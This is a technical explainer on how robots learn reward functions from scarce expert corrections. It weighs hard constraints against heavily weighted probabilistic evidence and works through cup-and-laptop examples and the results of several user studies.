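# Scarce expert corrections in reward learning: hard constraints or heavily weighted evidence

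## What a correction tells a robot about its reward

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers from people's behaviour and feedback what they want, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. It learns a reward function, a rule that scores trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a robot passes through in one run, and the robot plans to get a high score. Researchers took this approach because hand-written reward functions fail easily. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a designer who tunes a robot arm by raising the weight on efficiency until the motion looks smooth in one setting, but in another setting the arm may pass too close to a person.

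A person can give a robot feedback by demonstrating the whole task, comparing two recorded runs, pushing the arm while it moves (a correction) or hitting the stop button. Some feedback is scarce because only experts can give it and they have little time. Other feedback is plentiful, such as paid raters' comparisons of thousands of pairs of clips. The two will eventually disagree, so the designer needs a rule for how much the expert's few inputs count. One design treats each expert input as a hard constraint and discards every reward function that contradicts it. The other keeps every reward function as a candidate and treats the expert's input as heavily weighted evidence. Both designs need a way to infer something about the reward from a single correction.

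For a long time robots made no such inference. Under impedance control, the usual scheme for arms that work near people, the arm behaves like a spring and damper around its planned path, so it yields to a push and then returns to that path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is an observation about the task's objective, and that the robot should use it after the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tested this with ten people at Berkeley, who had to correct a cup-carrying arm that had the wrong objective. In one task, the arm carried the cup over a laptop. Across all the tasks, people spent less effort and less time pushing when the arm learned from them than when it only yielded. The study was small, and the researchers told participants what the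 right behaviour was, so it supports the claim that pushes carry usable information but provides little evidence about how far to trust any single push.

### Scoring a path

The cup and the laptop make a convenient example, and a fairly standard one: Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use a laptop task too. The designer picks features, which are measurable properties of a state such as whether the cup is above the laptop. The robot adds up each feature along the trajectory ξ to get a list of totals, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of the totals:

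r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The person knows the weights θ, at least implicitly, but the robot does not. The robot's hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider, is given by the possible values of θ. If the designer forgot the laptop feature, no value of θ can represent a wish to avoid the laptop.

Suppose the short path is 4 units long, with 2 of them above the laptop, and a detour is 5 units long with none above it. Candidate reward function A subtracts one point per unit of length and another point per unit above the laptop. Candidate B subtracts only the point per unit of length. The detour then scores 1 point higher than the short path under A (−5 against −6) and 1 point lower under B (−5 against −4). The arm sets off on the short path, and an expert pushes it onto the detour.

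### How much one push is worth

If people always chose the better option, that push would settle the matter. They don't, so most of the field models people as noisily rational. In the Boltzmann model the probability that a person chooses option c from a set of options rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person errs less. Jeon and colleagues justify this Boltzmann model on more than convenience. Suppose a person settles for "good enough" and falls short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Of all the distributions over choices with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, which means it builds in no further assumption.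 Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

With only two options, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the other's. In this example, the expert has β = 4. If A is the true reward function, the gap is +1 and the expert makes this push with probability 98.2%. If B is true, the gap is −1 and the probability is 1.8%.

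Bayes' rule turns these figures into a belief about the reward:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The robot's belief in each reward function after the push is proportional to its belief before the push times the probability of the push under that function. The push is about 55 times more likely under A than under B, so a robot that started out undecided between them now gives A a probability of 98.2%.

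Ratios like this are easier to handle as logarithms, because then they add. The unit of the natural logarithm is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The expert's push provides 4 nats of evidence in favour of A, since e⁴ is about 55. When the gaps under the two candidates are equal and opposite, as here, the number of nats is β times the size of the gap. If the expert makes the same correction on three separate runs, the total is 12 nats, or odds of roughly 163,000 to 1.

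The large odds from just three pushes depend entirely on setting β to 4. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about learning rewards from people's choices between model outputs, notes that standard methods treat β as one fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Some work gives each kind of input its own value. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, sets one β for simulated demonstrations and another for simulated preferences. A value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves each probability above unchanged.

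### Adding up the sources

When feedback arrives from several sources, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate inputs and let each input have its own β. In logarithms this is a sum:

log P(r | all inputs) = log P(r) + Σ log P(expert input | r) + Σ log P(crowd input | r) + constant

The result is the pooled posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after the system has combined all its feedback. A designer who wants the expert to count for more can multiply the expert's sum by a likelihood weight w. This differs from raising the expert's β.

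Crowd raters also choose between the short path and the detour. Each pick of the detour shifts the balance by 0.1 nats towards A, and each pick of the short path shifts it by the same amount towards B. In the choice model, this corresponds to a rater with β = 0.1, who picks the better path 52.5% of the time. A single pick multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, but the shifts from all the raters are added together.

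The multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent given the reward function, meaning that once the true reward is fixed, one person's mistake must not make another's more likely. Losey and colleagues assume the same of successive pushes on the arm, and mention later work that drops the assumption. This is a strong assumption for a crowd. If every rater watches from a camera angle that hides the laptop, their errors will all be in the same direction, but the sum above still counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

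### Every input as a choice

So far this section has treated a correction as a choice between two paths. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* argues more broadly that nearly any human input can be modelled as a choice, once the modeller specifies a set of options and a grounding. The options are those the person was choosing from, and they may be implicit. The grounding maps each option to a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories), because the reward function can score only trajectories.

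Switching the robot off shows why both are necessary. Nobody can score a button press directly, but the person's two options, pressing the button or doing nothing, each correspond to a trajectory. The robot finishes its planned path if the person does nothing, and stays where it is for the rest of the run if they press the button. The press then becomes a comparison between those two trajectories and gives evidence about the reward like any other comparison.

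A push changes the arm's configuration at one moment, and the grounding smoothly bends the rest of the path to match while keeping the endpoints fixed. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues admit that implicit option sets like this one are risky, since the robot never observes them and the modeller may get them wrong.

For each kind of input Jeon and colleagues give two forms, a constraint and a probability. Here are the five that matter for scarce expert feedback and for the crowd:

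| Input | Constraint form | Probabilistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | r(demonstrated path) ≥ r(ξ) for every trajectory ξ | exp(β·r(demonstrated path)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ)), over every trajectory ξ |
| Correction | r(path bent by the push) ≥ r(path bent by q) for every possible push q | exp(β·r(path bent by the push)) / Σ exp(β·r(path bent by q)), over every possible push q |
| Improvement | r(improved path) ≥ r(robot's path) | exp(β·r(improved path)) / [exp(β·r(improved path)) + exp(β·r(robot's path))] |
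| Comparison | r(picked path) ≥ r(rejected path) | exp(β·r(picked path)) / [exp(β·r(picked path)) + exp(β·r(rejected path))] |
| Switching off | r(halted path) ≥ r(robot's path) | exp(β·r(halted path)) / [exp(β·r(halted path)) + exp(β·r(robot's path))] |

### From probability to constraint

The middle column is what the right-hand column turns into as β goes to infinity. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β·r(c)):

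P(c | r) = 1 / Σ exp(β·[r(c′) − r(c)])

The chosen option contributes 1 to the sum. As β grows, the term for a rival with lower reward shrinks to 0, and the term for a rival with higher reward grows without limit. So if the chosen option has a higher reward under r than every rival, its probability tends to 1. If any rival has a higher reward, the probability tends to 0, and Bayes' rule then permanently rules out that reward function. The remaining reward functions, which satisfy every constraint imposed so far, form the feasible set.

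In the cup example, the expert's push restricts the weights to those for which θ(length) − 2·θ(laptop) ≥ 0. With the length weight at −1, the laptop weight must be −0.5 or lower, which keeps candidate A, whose laptop weight is −1, and eliminates candidate B, whose laptop weight is 0. The probabilistic form approximates this constraint but never fully eliminates B. Under B, the push has probability 1.8% when β is 4 and about 0.005% when β is 10. The probability stays above zero at any finite β, so later evidence can still make B likely again.

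The columns differ slightly when options tie. If k options tie for best, the limiting probability is 1/k, but the inequality accepts the reward function without reducing its weight. A reward function that assigns zero to everything makes all options tie, so it satisfies every constraint in the table. In their own experiments, Jeon and colleagues search only weight vectors of length one, which excludes it.

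They also apply the constraint form to a robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate weight vectors. A hand-written reward that behaves well in two training environments removes many of them, and one improvement removes more. After one comparison, every remaining candidate produces the right path in all four environments, including two not used in the hand-tuning. This is very fast learning, but every input in this case study agreed with the true weights, so no constraint could have ruled them out.

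### Strong constraints and weak ones

The inequalities in the table differ a good deal in strength. On this model, a person who demonstrates a path asserts that no other path the robot could take is better. A person who improves a path asserts only that the new one is at least as good as the one the robot was about to take. Switching the robot off is weaker still in practice, because the person asserts that standing still from that moment is better than carrying on, and the robot learns nothing directly about what it should have done.

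Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure the difference between feedback types as the volume of weight space that remains feasible. With five inputs of each type, demonstrations leave the smallest region because each one imposes many constraints, while a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop imposes only one. Stops leave the largest region. With unlimited inputs, comparisons leave the smallest region because they can rank any two trajectories, while the other types are tied to a shared starting point or to a single run. These results apply to a teacher who makes no errors.

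Papers define "correction" differently. Larian and colleagues use the word for what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement, a two-way choice between the corrected path and the robot's own. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also defines a correction as a change that makes the robot's segment better. The stricter definition in the table requires the push to beat every other push, and the two definitions can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the expert pushes too gently and the cup ends up on a path 4.5 units long, with 1 unit still above the laptop. Under A, this path scores −5.5, better than the short path's −6, so the improvement definition keeps A. It rules out B, under which the score fell from −4 to −4.5. The strict definition rules out A as well, because a firmer push would have reached the full detour at −5, so a slightly soft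 push is enough to eliminate both candidates.

The figure of 4 nats per correction applies to the two-way reading, where the choice is between the detour and the short path. Under the many-option reading, it would depend on which other pushes the designer included.

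## The case for treating expert corrections as hard constraints

Supporters of hard constraints argue that a correction expresses something an expert can reliably know. Someone watching a robot arm usually can't write down the weights of her own reward function, and she may not be able to demonstrate the ideal path. But she can see that the current path is wrong and roughly which way would be better. Supporters therefore think that when she pushes the arm, the robot should rule out every reward function that contradicts the push. The designer then doesn't have to estimate β, which is hard to do from a handful of corrections. A handful may also be enough, because each correction can eliminate a large part of the hypothesis space, and no other feedback can restore it.

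A critic can correctly reply that a hard constraint also has a β, which is infinite. The position therefore depends heavily on how much the robot infers from each push. If the expert claims very little with a push, she is plausibly never wrong about it. The aim of the most developed version of the position is to find a claim weak enough to trust completely but still strong enough to learn from.

### Inequalities and the zero reward

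Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working back from behaviour to the reward function it optimises, began with inequalities. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described every reward function that fits an expert's policy, meaning her choice of action in each state, when the world has finitely many states. If the policy is optimal, then in every state the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. In matrix form, for every other action a:

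(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P\* and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's action and under a, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the expert's policy from there on. The learner knows everything in the formula except R, so each row is a linear inequality in R. A world with 25 states and 4 actions gives 75 inequalities.

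R = 0 satisfies all of these constraints, as it did those in the earlier table, and so does any reward that is the same in every state. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the solutions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they wanted a reward function that clearly separates good policies from bad ones, so they used an optimisation that favours rewards under which the expert's actions are better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The expert made no claim about the margin, so it is the designer's addition.

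Corrections avoid part of this problem. An expert who demonstrates a path claims only that no alternative is better, which is true under the zero reward. Interrupting a robot implies that something else is strictly better than what it is doing. All behavior is equally good under the zero reward, so one correction rules it out.

### The claim in a directional correction

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, built a learning method on strict claims of this kind. They work with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and the cost of a run is

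J(θ) = θ · Φ + g

Φ is again the list of feature totals and θ the list of weights, now with the sign flipped. The extra term g is a fixed penalty on the final state, for instance for stopping far from the goal, and the robot doesn't have to learn it. The person has true weights θ\*. In round k the robot has a guess θₖ, plans the path that minimises J(θₖ) and starts to follow it. The person watches and nudges the controls at some moment, for example by turning a wheel or adding thrust. (If she pushes an arm by the hand, the robot can convert the contact force into torques at the joints.) Call the nudge aₖ. The assumption is:

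−∇J(θ\*) · aₖ > 0

From the robot's current path, ∇J(θ\*) is the direction in the space of controls in which the true cost rises fastest, and −∇J(θ\*) is the direction in which it falls fastest. The dot product is positive whenever the nudge is less than 90 degrees from −∇J(θ\*). The expert therefore claims that a small change in roughly the direction of her nudge would be an improvement. She doesn't claim that this direction is the best one. She also doesn't claim to have pushed by the right amount, since doubling the nudge doesn't change the sign of the product.

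Half of all possible nudges satisfy this condition, so a person who nudged at random would be right half the time, and it doesn't take much expertise to do a lot better. This is the main reason to think an expert's directional claims could be reliable enough to treat as hard constraints.

### From a push to a cut

The cost is a weighted sum, so its gradient is linear in the weights:

∇J(θ) = H₁θ + H₂∇g

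The matrices H₁ and H₂ depend on the planned path and on how a change in the controls at one moment alters the states that follow. The robot can compute both from its own plan and its model of its dynamics. Substituting this into the assumption gives Lemma 1 of the paper:

nₖ · θ\* + bₖ < 0, where nₖ = H₁ᵀaₖ and bₖ = aₖᵀH₂∇g

The robot knows nₖ and bₖ, so θ\* is the only unknown. The points where the left side equals zero form a line with two weights, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. The true weights lie strictly on one side, so the robot discards everything else. The feasible set starts as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and every correction removes part of it.

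Lemma 2 shows where the cut falls. The robot chose its path by minimising the cost under θₖ, so the gradient there is zero under those weights: H₁θₖ + H₂∇g = 0. Taking the dot product with aₖ gives nₖ · θₖ + bₖ = 0. The robot's current guess therefore always lies exactly on the boundary of the cut, and the direction of the expert's push sets only the boundary's angle. Intuitively, if the current guess were correct, the path would already be the best one nearby, so no nudge could be a strict improvement.

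The second half of Lemma 2 is that no cut removes θ\*, provided that θ\* was in the starting box and every correction satisfied the assumption. Jin and colleagues admit that nobody can check in advance whether the box contains θ\*. They recommend starting with a large box, or starting with a small one and enlarging it if the robot settles on motion the person doesn't want.

A toy problem with two weights shows the geometry. Suppose a path has two adjustable features: x is how far it swings sideways, away from the laptop, and z is how far it dips towards the table, so that a dropped cup has less far to fall. Let the cost be

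J = x² + z² − 2θ₁x − 2θ₂z

The squared terms are fixed and penalise any departure from the straight path, while θ₁ and θ₂ measure how much the person values the swing and the dip. The optimal path for given weights has x = θ₁ and z = θ₂, so each point in the space of weights also describes a path.

Suppose the feasible set starts as a square, with θ₁ running from 0 to 4 along the bottom and θ₂ from 0 to 4 up the side. The true weights are at (3.5, 1), and the robot's first guess is the centre, (2, 2). The expert pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. This push is within 90 degrees of the direction from (2, 2) to (3.5, 1), though it isn't ideal because the arm should also dip less. The cut is a vertical line through the middle of the square, and the robot keeps the right half. It then moves its guess to the middle of that half, (3, 2). The new path swings further out but dips as much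 as before, so the expert now pushes both outwards and upwards. The second cut passes through (3, 2) at right angles to this push, running diagonally from (2, 1) to (4, 3), and the robot keeps the part below it. After two pushes, the feasible set has shrunk from an area of 16 to 4 and still contains the true weights.

### The next guess and the number of corrections

The robot's guess sets the point the cut must pass through, but the expert decides the angle. If the guess were close to an edge, an unlucky angle would remove almost none of the feasible set, so the robot should guess somewhere central. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, which standard convex optimisation software can find efficiently. They rely on a 1988 theorem that a cut through this centre leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights.

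For r = 2 this bound is slightly too strong. If the remaining region is a triangle, a cut through its centre can leave five ninths of it, which is more than half. The examples in the paper all have at least four weights. Cutting through the centre of gravity instead would leave at most 63% of the volume for any number of weights, but that centre takes more computation to find.

If the robot stops once the volume is no larger than that of a cube with sides of 2ε, and R is the largest limit on any weight in the starting box, the number of corrections is at most

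K = r · log(R/ε) / −log(1 − 1/r)

In a simulated pendulum task with four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 55 corrections. In a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights and R = 4, it is 83. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so seven weights with R = 8 and the same ε would give 199. These figures are upper limits, and the pendulum task needed fewer corrections in practice. With simulated corrections that always pointed the right way, the pendulum's weights came close to the truth after about 20 corrections, and its motion after about 10.

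The theorem limits the volume of the feasible set, not the distance between the guess and the truth. With two weights and ε = 0.1, a strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide is small enough for the robot to stop, yet the reward functions at its two ends are 4 units apart. Jin and colleagues treat ε as an indicator of how close the guess is to θ\*. In their simulations the guess converged on the true weights, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee this.

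### Why direction alone avoids over-correction

Earlier methods also used the size of the correction. They assumed that the path after the push has a lower true cost than the path before it, which fails if the push overshoots by too much. In the toy problem, the true cost of a path is its squared distance from (3.5, 1), plus a constant. If the arm swings 0.5 too little and is otherwise right, a push of 0.8 improves the path by leaving it only 0.3 too far out, but a push of 1.2 makes it worse by leaving it 0.7 too far out. A robot that treats the second correction as an improvement would learn from a false assumption.

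A push satisfies the older assumption if it lands inside a circle around the ideal path, with a radius equal to the robot's current distance from that path. As the robot learns, the circle shrinks and the person has to be more and more precise. With directional corrections, the acceptable region is always half the space. Pushes of 0.8 and 1.2 both correctly indicate that the arm should swing out further.

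The directional reading also works when the expert pushes too gently. In the cup example, a slightly gentle push ruled out the true reward function under the strict definition of a correction. Under the directional reading, a gentle push towards the detour still supports candidate A and rules out candidate B.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of correction size on the simulated pendulum, comparing their directional method with an update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues had used. That rule changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features between the corrected path and the original, using a small fixed step size. With corrections of size 0.00125, the older rule progressed quickly, but its errors jumped after about 30 corrections. At 0.0008, it was stable but slow. The directional method converged at every size they tried.

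Using only the direction of each correction still leaves some risk near the end of learning. Once the robot is on the ideal path, the gradient of the true cost is zero, so no correction can satisfy the assumption that it points in a direction that lowers that cost. If the expert then makes one unnecessary correction, the resulting false constraint can permanently rule out the true reward function.

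### Tests with people

Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's College of Engineering, sixteen of them men, tried the method in two simulated games. Five had no background in robotics or a related field, and none had played the games before. In one game they taught an arm to reach a target around an obstacle, and in the other they taught a quadrotor to fly through a gate and land. They used a keyboard to correct the robots, which had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each player had five rounds per game with the directional method and five with the magnitude method, in varying order and without knowing which was which. In the magnitude method, holding a key longer made the correction bigger, up to a limit. A round failed if the robot hadn't completed the task after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

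| Average per player | Arm, direction | Arm, magnitude | Quadrotor, direction | Quadrotor, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.65% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections in a successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Failed early rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the number of failed early rounds in the quadrotor game (p = 0.09). The drop from eleven or twelve corrections to three or four is large, and it matters a lot if the expert giving them has little time.

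The study is weaker evidence for hard constraints as such. The magnitude method grew out of the probabilistic approach, but it keeps a single best guess and moves it a small step at a time. The cutting method takes much bigger steps. In one recorded round of the arm game, a single key press moved one weight from 0 to −1.5, a quarter of its permitted range, and the player needed only two more presses. A learner that kept a full probability distribution and treated each direction as strong evidence with a finite β might take steps just as large. The study included no such learner, so it doesn't compare a hard constraint with a heavily weighted version of the same constraint. Its results do support reading corrections as directions and guessing near the middle of the remaining possibilities.

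One novice, who was not one of the researchers, also tested the method on a real quadrotor, a Parrot Mambo, after a successful warm-up in the simulated game. On its first flight the quadrotor passed to the right of the gate, and the person nudged it left. On the second it flew too low, and they nudged it up. On the third it headed for the left pillar, and an automatic collision stop halted it. The person had already nudged it right, so that correction still counted, but the learning rule did not use the stop itself. On the fourth flight it went through the gate and landed on the target. The test shows that the method can work outside simulation, but one run with one person can't show how often.

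### Corrections that are right on average

People sometimes press the wrong key, so Jin and colleagues require the dot product to be positive only for the expert's average correction. The robot can collect several corrections before making one cut, either at different moments of a single run or over repeated runs of the same plan. In one recorded round of the quadrotor game, the player pressed "up" twice during the first flight, and the robot combined the two presses into one cut.

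The theory uses the expert's true average push, but a robot can average only a few pushes. Suppose an expert pushes left or right with equal force and chooses correctly 80% of the time. Her average push is in the right direction, so the relaxed assumption holds. But if the robot cuts after each push, a fifth of the cuts are wrong, and if it averages three independent pushes before each cut, about a tenth are still wrong. Averaging also uses up scarce corrections, since each cut now requires three pushes. Methods that tolerate some false inputs instead keep candidates that violate a few of the cuts.

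Averaging can't help when a person's corrections are aimed at different motions. An obstacle often leaves two good routes, one on each side. Jin and colleagues note that their method can fail if a person steers towards one acceptable motion in one round and a different one in the next, even though each correction is sensible on its own. The method also gives no warning when this happens. Every cut passes through a point inside the feasible set, so some reward functions always remain, however inconsistent the corrections are. Constraints collected in other ways, such as strict rankings of fixed pairs of paths, can together rule out every admissible reward function, which would at least alert the designer to the conflict.

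### How much of the space corrections exclude

The players made only three or four corrections, far below the ceilings of 55 and 83. This is partly because they stopped as soon as the robot completed the task, which happens well before the weights settle. After three cuts with five weights, the theorem guarantees only that at most 51% of the original volume remains, though the actual cuts may well have removed more. So there is fairly strong evidence that a handful of corrections can find good behaviour in one setting, but much weaker evidence that they can find the reward function.

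Work on machine teaching, which studies how a teacher should choose examples for a learner, suggests that corrections can be less informative than other inputs. Larian and colleagues measured the feasible set in one small gridworld after between 1 and 20 randomly chosen inputs of each type, over 100 repetitions. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of weights. Comparisons left a much wider region at first, but after 15 to 20 inputs it was nearly as narrow as the one left by demonstrations. With corrections, the size of the region levelled off and was still large after 20 inputs. A corrected path begins in the same state as the robot's own path, so new corrections tend to cut the region along much the same directions as earlier ones.

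This seems to conflict with the steady shrinkage that Jin and colleagues prove, but the two groups collect corrections differently. In the cutting method, the robot uses its most central guess to plan the path that the person corrects, so the next cut has to go through the middle of the remaining guesses. Random corrections often cut through regions that earlier ones have already excluded. The contrast suggests that what the robot is doing when the expert steps in matters about as much as how many corrections she gives.

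Comparisons also rule out more than corrections do when inputs are unlimited, but Larian and colleagues' proof requires at least two possible starting states. This advantage disappears for an arm that always starts from the same pose.

They also prove that if a direction in the space of weights doesn't affect the ranking of the paths available in one environment, no amount of feedback of any type in that environment can reveal the weight in that direction. A robot that never works near a laptop, for example, can't learn how its user feels about laptops. The thin strip can also arise this way. Every cut runs parallel to the untested direction, so the volume shrinks towards zero while the strip's length stays the same. The robot then behaves perfectly where it learned but may fail elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that when an agent's choices are partly random, even complete knowledge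 of its behaviour in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can resolve most of that ambiguity.

A designer with few expert corrections should therefore spread them over different environments. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that first picks the environments that expose the most new constraints, then the inputs within them. Using corrections alone, it needed about seven environments on average in both a simple gridworld and one with lava to avoid. The learned rewards produced optimal behaviour in unseen layouts of the simple gridworld and nearly optimal behaviour in the lava gridworld. The same number of corrections placed at random did clearly worse in both. The teacher in these experiments knew the true reward function and made no mistakes, so the results show the most that well-placed corrections can rule out.

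## The case for giving expert corrections a large likelihood weight

Experts make mistakes. Someone pushing a seven-jointed arm with one hand will often move it further than she meant to, or tilt the cup while lifting it. Supporters of the weighted design think the robot's beliefs should allow for this. At any finite β, no correction takes a reward function's probability to exactly zero, so later corrections can reverse the robot's beliefs. The expert's corrections can still dominate, as in the cup example, where three pushes give odds of 163,000 to 1. The robot can act on those odds without treating them as certainty.

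### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues treat the weights θ as known only to the person, and each push as a noisy observation of them. Ideally, the robot would keep a full probability distribution over θ and work out how good each possible push would be under every θ. No robot can compute this during a push, so they simplify the problem to one line of arithmetic.

The robot first turns the push into a whole path. If ξ_R is the path it planned, its guess at the path the person wants is

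ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H lists the person's force at each moment of the run, and is zero except at the moment of contact. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads that force smoothly along the path, so a shove at one point also bends the nearby parts of the path instead of leaving a spike. The number μ sets how far the path bends.

The robot then scores this path with a Boltzmann model in which β is fixed at 1, minus a penalty for effort:

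P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the right-hand side over every path the person could have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum with Laplace's method, which fits a bell curve around the robot's own planned path. The logarithm of the probability becomes

log P ≈ θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

They also need a prior. Before any push, the robot believes that θ lies near its starting estimate θ̂₀, with variance α, which adds −‖θ − θ̂₀‖²/2α. The effort penalty doesn't contain θ, so it plays no part in the choice of weights. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the most probable weights, and the same rule then applies to each later push:

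θ̂(new) = θ̂(old) + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

So the weights move by α times the difference in features between the path the person seems to want and the path the robot had planned. Suppose the cup-carrying arm starts with candidate B, a weight of −1 on length and 0 on the laptop. The feature totals are (4, 2) for the short path and (5, 0) for the detour, so a push from the short path to the detour changes them by (+1, −2). With α = 0.5, the new weights are (−0.5, −1). The detour now scores −2.5 and the short path −4, so the robot takes the detour without further help. With α = 0.1, it needs three such pushes before it prefers the detour. A larger α means the designer trusts the starting weights less, and each push counts for more.

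The rule keeps only the most probable θ, without recording how certain that estimate is. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found that it performed almost as well as a fuller solution computed offline. On a seven-point scale, participants in the 2017 experiment rated how well the robot understood the task at 5.1 on average when it learned and 1.7 when it only yielded. They didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict (4.7 against 4.9). The other robot never learned, so these ratings don't compare a weighted update with a hard constraint.

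### Pushes that change too much

In the cup example, the push also moved the weight on length from −1 to −0.5. The expert wanted the arm to avoid the laptop, but this change lowered the robot's estimate of how much she minds long paths. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and it is common because a person can rarely change one feature of an arm's motion without changing others.

To fix this, they assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot works out which one, in practice by picking the feature that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the laptop feature changed by 2 and length by 1, so with α = 0.5 the new weights are (−1, −1), which is candidate A. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later, but if she means to change two things with one push, the robot ignores one of them.

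In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose replaying the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects in the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, with a harmless cup next to the laptop, none of their models could learn from guided arm motions that the laptop was the object to avoid, but one learned it from edits that moved the laptop away. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study. Still, the test shows a limit of weighting corrections heavily, because if a push fits two explanations equally well, giving it ten times the weight doesn't favor either one.

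### Corrections that make sense only together

Bajcsy and colleagues multiply the probabilities of successive pushes, which treats each push as a separate judgement. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied a task where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag, she has to push one arm first, which stretches or squeezes the bag a little, and then push the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own wrongly learns that she doesn't mind the bag being stretched or squeezed.

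Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For K corrections that produce the paths ξ₁ to ξ_K, with pushes a₁ to a_K, they define the accumulated evidence for θ as

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−t) · r(ξₜ; θ) − c · Σ‖aₜ‖²

The first sum rewards every intermediate path as well as the last one, and the decay factor δ controls how much the earlier paths count. The second sum charges for effort, so a reward function under which some of the pushes were unnecessary becomes less plausible. The likelihood then compares this total with D\*(θ), the highest total that any sequence of K corrections could have reached under θ:

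P(sequence | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(D\*(θ))

The denominator solves the problem with the bag. If the person wants the bag moved and intact, even her best possible sequence squeezes it for a moment, so a brief squeeze counts only slightly against that reward function. Finding D\* takes a lot of computation, because the best sequence depends on when to push as well as how. Li and colleagues sample many possible timings and optimise the pushes for each. They do this in advance for a set of candidate reward functions, so the robot only needs to evaluate the numerator during the task.

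Nine people tried the grocery task on two real robot arms, with five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right reward function out of three.

| Method | Correct reward function identified |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.2% |
| Each push treated as independent | 31.1% |
| Final path only | 53.3% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the independent method learned nothing useful. It also tended to get worse during an episode, with the right reward function sometimes ranked first early on but falling behind as more corrections came in. In a separate online study with 15 people steering simulated robots, using only the final path worked about as well as using the whole sequence with one robot, but much worse with two.

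The study is small, with only three candidates, but the gap is wide. The result should also caution supporters of large weights, since the method that failed was probabilistic. It failed because its model of how people give corrections was wrong, and a higher β or w would have made the robot confident in the wrong answer sooner.

### One learner for several kinds of feedback

A designer who already expresses corrections as probabilities can add other feedback to the same sum. Mehta and Losey do this in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, and they also drop the list of features. A neural network scores each state, and the training data are all comparisons between paths. For a demonstration, the network learns to score the person's path above slightly distorted copies of it. For a correction, it learns to score the corrected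 segment above the robot's original segment and also above distorted copies of the correction. Preferences are rankings of the robot's own runs, and the network learns to reproduce their order. The training loss is the sum of the three parts:

L(θ) = L(demonstrations) + L(corrections) + L(preferences)

A correction is therefore treated as two claims, a safe one and a risky one that no nearby path is better than the corrected path. The risky claim is false whenever the person pushes a little too gently. Because the comparison is probabilistic, a push that is too gentle misleads the network without ruling anything out.

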